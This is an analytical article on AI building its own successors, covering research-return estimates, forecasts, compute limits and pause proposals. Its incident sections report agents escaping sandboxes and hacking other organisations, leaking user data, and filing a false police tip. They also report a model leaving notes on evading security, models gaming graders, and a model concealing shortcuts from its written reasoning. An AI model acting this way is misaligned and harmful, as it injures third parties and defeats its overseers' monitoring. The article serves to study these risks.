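So a small difference in r matters a great deal, and researchers don't know r very precisely. They estimate it by comparing how fast efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes efficiency to have grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli sets this beside earlier estimates for several fields:

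| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli's own estimate for AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The ranges don't all use the same confidence level, but every one except the range for language models includes 1. Language models are the most relevant field, which favours the argument. However, that estimate measures research effort by counting authors who published in the field, which is a crude substitute for the work done inside companies. Computing power also grew quickly during the years studied, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips, in which case the true r is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's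 main training, and including them would raise r.

Using the more favourable estimates of r, Chan and colleagues calculated that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if AI did all the research, r stayed at its estimated level and nothing else got in the way. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Tadepalli adds a condition about capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI becomes cheaper to run but some tasks still need people, those tasks limit how fast research can go. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. Capability seems to be improving fast enough, since by Tadepalli's estimate each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. Both conditions held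 in 49% of 200,000 simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

These calculations concern a future in which AI does most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop can already sustain itself. By their figures, gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes algorithms about 15% more efficient, so the loop sustains itself if one extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at around 9% since the launch of coding agents.

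At 9%, each point gained leads to roughly 0.6 of another point, which leads to another 0.36, and so on, for about 1.5 extra points in all. AI then speeds up progress, but the extra gains shrink toward zero unless people or new chips keep adding to them.

The 9% figure is based on engineers' reported productivity and may be too high for the models it covers. But Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the gain per point is rising, and their paper is from September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, agree that the gains haven't reached the threshold. They expect the gap to keep narrowing as companies automate more research.

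### Whether AI can choose the problems

Claude could write all the code and run all the experiments and still be unable to build its successor if it takes a person to tell which problems are worth working on. Anthropic raised this objection in the June paper and replied that AI rarely advances through great ideas. Inventions like the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading models, come years apart. In between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, work that Claude does well.

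That reply shows that AI may not need genius, but it still needs judgement to decide which of a hundred small fixes deserves an expensive training run. Even the best model was not much better than chance at choosing between research proposals. Anthropic also suggests that AI may learn judgement the way it learned to explain jokes, which it couldn't do for a while. This is possible, but it's a guess based on other skills.

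Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, interviewed two researchers who disagree about this. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, compares self-improving AI to image generators a decade ago, which made poor pictures at first but improved very quickly. He thinks solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining. He co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI.

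Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford, is more doubtful. People still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and Yang thinks checking the results is the larger gap. If an AI can't tell whether its change helped, the self-improvement loop may stop after one round.

Yang's objection fits the test results, since Claude does best where a program can score the answer. Some parts of AI development can be scored this way, such as making training code run faster. But there can be a limit to how much those parts can improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency and so can at most double its speed. They expect AI to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up on the parts AI can improve until the other parts hold it back.

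Research could speed up a lot even if it always needed human judgement. If people had to keep doing 5% of the work at their present speed, research could still go up to twenty times as fast, by Amdahl's law. AI wouldn't be building its successors alone, but the people in charge would have far less time to notice mistakes.

Other critics think Anthropic's evidence is too far from its conclusion to support it. *RSI Is the New AGI* emphasised in June that an agent that fixes what an engineer asks it to fix isn't managing a research programme. In the same piece, Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA, told readers to expect AI to take longer to build its own successors than Anthropic does. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa argued that more AI-written code shows the technology is helpful,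 not that it has made "a great leap". Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train".

The critics were right about the 80% figure, but they were commenting in June. By August, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research and development. Anyone who doubts that AI could come to build its own successors now has to explain why that share would stop growing.

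### Computing power, energy and time

Matthew Barnett expects data and computing power to limit AI's ability to build its own successors. He co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate software engineering completely, so he has no obvious reason to play down what AI can do.

Companies probably have enough chips to run the AI researchers themselves. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a full working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

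Those millions would need chips for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, is the main attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Chan and colleagues take its limited data to mean that the answer depends on the size of the experiments. A software-driven explosion might be possible if small experiments are a good guide to what works in large models, but not if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves, because they make experiments and training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

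In Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, who studies these scenarios at the research organisation Forethought and takes them seriously, called limited computing power the strongest objection to them. More chips would help, but they require factories, power stations and grid connections, which take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower loop in which better AI earns more money and the developer spends it on chips. So a shortage of chips could delay the acceleration without ending it.

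Data could limit progress too. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In maths and coding, models can learn from their own attempts, because a program can check the answers. In biology they may have to wait for laboratory results. AI might therefore get better quickly at improving AI but much more slowly at other things.

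In the example with r at 1.2, the doublings get so short that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years, which is impossible. Ord shows that growth of this kind requires the time per round to shrink towards zero, but a large training run can take three months or more. If every round takes at least three months, the rounds in the example stop getting shorter after the tenth. By then AI would already be about 4,000 times as efficient as at the start, so a minimum training time rules out infinite progress but still allows enough to change the world.

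### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic's June paper described three scenarios. In one, the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. This might happen because more data and computing power can't produce a great researcher's judgement, or because energy and chips run short. Anthropic considers this scenario unlikely, since every capability it can measure has kept rising.

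That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an S-curve looks like an exponential until its growth starts to slow. A company on either curve would have seen much the same thing so far.

Anthropic thinks the gains will probably keep compounding while people choose the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The work people still do would become the bottleneck.

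The remaining possibility is full recursive self-improvement. The pace of AI progress would then depend on computing power and on how quickly AI finds more efficient methods. People would mostly oversee and check the work. Anthropic calls this plausible if present trends continue. It is least certain about what would happen to alignment. Capable models might solve alignment problems that researchers haven't, or today's rare misbehaviour might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

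The current evidence fits the middle scenario best. But that scenario could be a stage on the way to full self-improvement, and Anthropic's June data can't show how long it would last.

### Forecasts

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the June paper, thinks there is a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he described a system that people could tell to make a better version of itself and that would do so completely autonomously. He based this forecast on the trend in the technology, which he expected to speed up further if it changed at all. In October 2025, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, Clark wrote that AI was only improving "bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

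Clune's forecast in July 2026 was much more cautious than Clark's, with a chance of about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Both work for companies that would benefit if investors believed in self-improving AI, so commercial interest doesn't explain why their numbers differ so much.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts several times this year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast dates moved only slightly earlier in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) switched to a method based on how much AI speeds up engineers.

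The forecasts changed far more in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave only a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

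METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the views of Lifland and colleagues more than anything else did. They calculated from it that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. They also infer that each point on the capabilities index has recently added more to research productivity than before, which suggests that the 9% figure from September is already too low.

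Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the group has moved in the right direction but slightly too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). He also argues that many people should have revised their views months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, goes further than the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

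The November forecasts don't depend entirely on METR. Extending the trend in self-reported productivity gives a superhuman AI researcher in mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. When Lifland and colleagues adjust their own model to match METR's estimate, its median forecast is February 2027, but they haven't determined why the model was so wrong in August. A date in 2027 is a serious forecast backed by several kinds of evidence, though much of that evidence comes from one company and covers little more than a year.

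## Judging the warnings about agents and safeguards

The Cybernews editorial that mentioned the 80% figure and agents testing safeguards had the headline "AI builds its own successors – will it outsmart us?" The headline was premature, because people still supervised the development of new models. Walsh's warning about safeguards was better supported. By November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during development or testing.

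### How the code and the safeguards are connected

To write a company's code, an agent needs access to the company's systems so it can open files, run programs and start jobs on other machines. The software that limits and monitors agents is also code that someone has to maintain, so as agents take over more of the programming, they work closer to the controls that are supposed to restrict them.

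AI companies are also using AI to help guard AI. OpenAI's statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) predicted that models would soon drive most security work, "including defending against other models". Anthropic already has Claude check code before it is merged. A guard model may have the same blind spots as the model it watches, particularly if the two were trained similarly.

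Faults could also pass from one model to the next. A model that helps develop its successor may write some of the examples the successor learns from, or the program that scores the successor's answers. If the older model sometimes makes a failing test pass without fixing the bug, a scoring program it writes might accept the same trick. Training would then make the new model more likely to use it.

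Whether such a fault grows or fades depends on how much of it each generation passes on. If it appears in a fraction f₀ of the first model's tasks, and each new model shows it k times as often as the last, then after n generations the fraction is:

$$f_n = f_0\,k^{\,n}$$

If k is 2, a fault that appears in one task in a thousand will appear in about one in eight after seven generations. If k is 0.5, because people find and correct half of it each time, it will appear in fewer than one in 100,000. In June, Anthropic said that developers might be unable to build the tools needed to tell which trend they were on. Correcting faults between generations also takes time, so the worry is more serious if the generations come faster.

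The closest thing to a reported case of this kind involves an OpenAI model. In July, Schlak passed on a Reuters report that the model had left notes in the company's systems on how later versions could get around internal security measures. That would be alarming if true, but the account is second-hand and rests on several unnamed sources. Such notes could affect a later model only if it read them or was trained on them, and Schlak doesn't report that any model did.

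### OpenAI's incidents and pauses

Misbehaviour during ordinary work is the strongest evidence about how a model behaves, because nobody set it up. Misbehaviour in training is weaker evidence, since later training may remove it. Tests that researchers build to tempt a model are weaker still as a guide to behaviour elsewhere, because the researchers choose the temptation and the model may recognise the test. This ranking does not reflect the amount of harm, and some of the worst damage in 2026 came from test runs that reached real computers.

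OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from ordinary work in July, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, so the company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. According to OpenAI, persistence helps such a model solve hard problems but also gives it more chances to do something unwanted.

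This effect can be large. If a model takes an unwanted action with probability p at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one unwanted action in n steps is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong, a task of 50 steps goes wrong 0.5% of the time and a task of 5,000 steps goes wrong 39% of the time. So a model can become riskier as its time horizon grows, even if its failure rate per step stays the same.

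OpenAI published that account on 20 July. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the company discovered the same day that a swarm of its agents was attacking the AI company Hugging Face. Thousands of agents had left their sandbox, a closed environment for testing models, and hundreds had joined the attack. Schlak reports that the agents stole data and that the intrusion went unnoticed for several days.

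OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents in which agents it was testing took unauthorised actions on the internet. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. These incidents harmed people and organisations that had no part in the tests.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. Another reason for the slowdown was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*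 that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

The August changes included stronger barriers between research jobs and the internet, and much wider monitoring. OpenAI had previously concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a certain capability used tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

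The new arrangements failed about a month later. On 20 September, an agent working on an information-search test gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have and sent queries to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown didn't work and the run continued for another two and a half hours. That was about two hours longer than the August rules allowed.

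Kahn's account of the September escape doesn't mention any damage like that of July. But the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI hadn't responded to questions about it when Kahn's article came out.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Since then, it has run frontier training without live internet access and used its strongest models to keep testing the barriers, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, adds that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

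That is a direct response to September, when the problem was detected but stopping the run didn't go well. But the 35 seconds start when someone or something gives the order, so this doesn't help with behaviour that nobody notices. Outside researchers who tested OpenAI's internal monitoring also found gaps in it.

OpenAI has also said that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* follows the example of aviation and nuclear power, where operators make a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe. OpenAI conceded that its arguments for AI can't yet be as rigorous, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

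OpenAI's record is strong evidence that safeguards are lagging behind what agents can do, but much weaker evidence that the agents want freedom for its own sake. The agent in the September incident was looking for information, as assigned, and seems to have pursued that task past a limit. That is little comfort to anyone whose website an agent attacks, but it affects what developers need to fix.

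### What Anthropic has disclosed about Claude

Claude has been involved in fewer known incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that these incidents covered six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The rate could be much higher among runs that really had an internet connection, so the overall figure doesn't measure how often Claude misbehaves when it has the chance.

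Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while collecting records to share with METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the company had missed it for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. An automated first pass through roughly 481 million records flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases of similar or worse severity. The search did find the four known incidents again, which is reassuring. But it relied on Claude to recognise misbehaviour by Claude, so it could have missed other cases if the reviewing model and the model under review shared a blind spot.

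All four incidents happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. As is normal in such tests, the models were running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports a similar case at Meta, where a testing company's configuration mistake preceded a break-in by a model under development.

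Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the Claude incidents partly to a failure of operational security, but also to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, which means arguing towards a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

That diagnosis also covered a case that is harder to explain as a misunderstanding about internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. It too was running without its usual safeguards against hacking, so the case is a better guide to the model's own tendencies than to what customers would see.

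*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed more incidents on 9 October. Its agents had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia, submitted a federal form despite instructions not to, and obtained data from a state website without paying. These incidents were much smaller in scale than the attack on Hugging Face, but a false tip can waste police time or bring suspicion on an innocent person. Submitting the form was the clearest breach because it violated an explicit instruction.

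None of these cases shows that AI-written code caused a failure. Most of the incidents involved OpenAI's models, while the 80% figure is about Anthropic's codebase. In the four hacking tests, the configuration mistake was in a third party's environment, and Claude was doing a security exercise rather than adding code to Anthropic's products. The same thing could have happened even if people had written all of Anthropic's code. The 80% figure is relevant in a more limited way, as an indication of how much work Anthropic gives to agents and therefore how many chances a rare fault has to appear.

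### Google's findings on Gemini 4 Argon

Google's October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* presents evidence from training and from tests designed to tempt a model to misbehave. In rare cases during training, Argon tried to game its grading. The Claude agents in April's research project similarly exploited the scoring system, so this behavior isn't limited to one company's models.

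Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check what a model is doing. Google also reported that in one training run, it accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. The model then discussed fewer shortcuts openly but took more of them without mentioning them. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have seen a great improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

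This also matters for OpenAI, whose monitoring relies partly on written reasoning. Fortune (2026) pointed out in August that a model's reasoning doesn't always reflect its real aims. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. OpenAI also monitors what a model does with its tools and checks its internal activity for warning signs, which should catch some of what the reasoning leaves out. But the Google case shows that developers can accidentally teach a model to conceal things.

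Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. This reassuring result counts against the idea that every advanced model will attack its safeguards whenever it gets the chance. How much more it shows depends on the number and variety of the tests. A model with a 1% chance of misbehaving in each test would still pass 300 in a row about 5% of the time. A model may also recognise a staged test, so good behaviour there doesn't guarantee good behaviour in real work.

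### Proposals to slow down

In June, Anthropic said that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with a way for each to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thought that one company could pause alone immediately, but that this would achieve much less because it would mainly change who was in the lead.

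The company had acted on a similar view in February, when it dropped a pledge to train models only if it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors continued.

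The pressure to slow down grew after the July incidents. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Meanwhile, US lawmakers stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. In September, Amodei also called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call.

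On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

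Amodei also proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He described it as a spectrum, with AI that writes code to filter training data at one end and AI that builds successor after successor without human understanding at the other. To draw a line between them, he suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. This would give people time to study the new model first.

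Anthropic has started to do some of this voluntarily. It will try a 14-day version of the waiting period. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. It has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

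So Anthropic paused alone, on a small scale, after saying in June that this would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause. Amodei justifies the decision by what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on others to copy them. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Their proposal doesn't prove that the race to the top works, because OpenAI had already paused twice after its own incidents.

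### Objections to slowing down

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, usually at the expense of competitors. Sacks had made the same accusation before June, and Anthropic rejected it.

The charge has some merit. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock-market debut (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it can afford mandatory tests and permanent evaluators more easily than smaller companies can. Slowing down may also cost Anthropic less than it seems, since its shares rose on the news of the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind does little to answer the charge, because large companies could all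 benefit from rules that keep smaller ones out.

But the rules cover companies that train frontier models, so they would apply to Anthropic first and let the government block its releases. Amodei also opposes letting companies use compliance with the rules as a shield against lawsuits, which would be odd if he were trying to write rules in his own favour. Even if Anthropic's motives were entirely commercial, the incidents at OpenAI would still need a response.

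Other critics think the plan does too little. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project estimates how much Anthropic's measures would postpone dangerous AI. Its figures are medians from a model, with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
| --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
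| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's staff and their agents can keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the next model can use those methods when its training starts. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, but even several times that would be short.

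Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since six weeks can put Anthropic at a serious disadvantage and still make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Postponing that arrival also wasn't the main purpose of the delay. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, or to remove a fault that the next model would otherwise inherit, the delay will have been worth more than the 2 or 3 days of postponement.

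Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the assumption that careful work can make the risks very small. He thinks Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it, and that Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate. He also argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence while trying to set an example, that its racing leads others to race, and that it could still set an example from second place. Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also accelerates AI, and that Anthropic has surely handled this tension imperfectly.

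The dispute is mostly about how long a slowdown would have to last. The AI Futures Project thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would probably fit within that lead, but a slowdown of many years would outlast it and so require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei also wants to work with China on safety but rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

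An agreement would be hard to enforce. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that its inputs have many other uses. A data centre full of chips could be training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. Developers would be strongly tempted to cheat, because one that kept training in secret while the others stopped could take the lead.

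Evaluators inside companies are a partial answer, since someone with an employee's access would have a good chance of noticing a large secret training run. This could work in the United States if Congress required it, but in China it would need that country's consent. Anthropic notes that countries have verified agreements on other dangerous technologies, such as the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Those arrangements took decades to build, and Anthropic doesn't think there is that much time.
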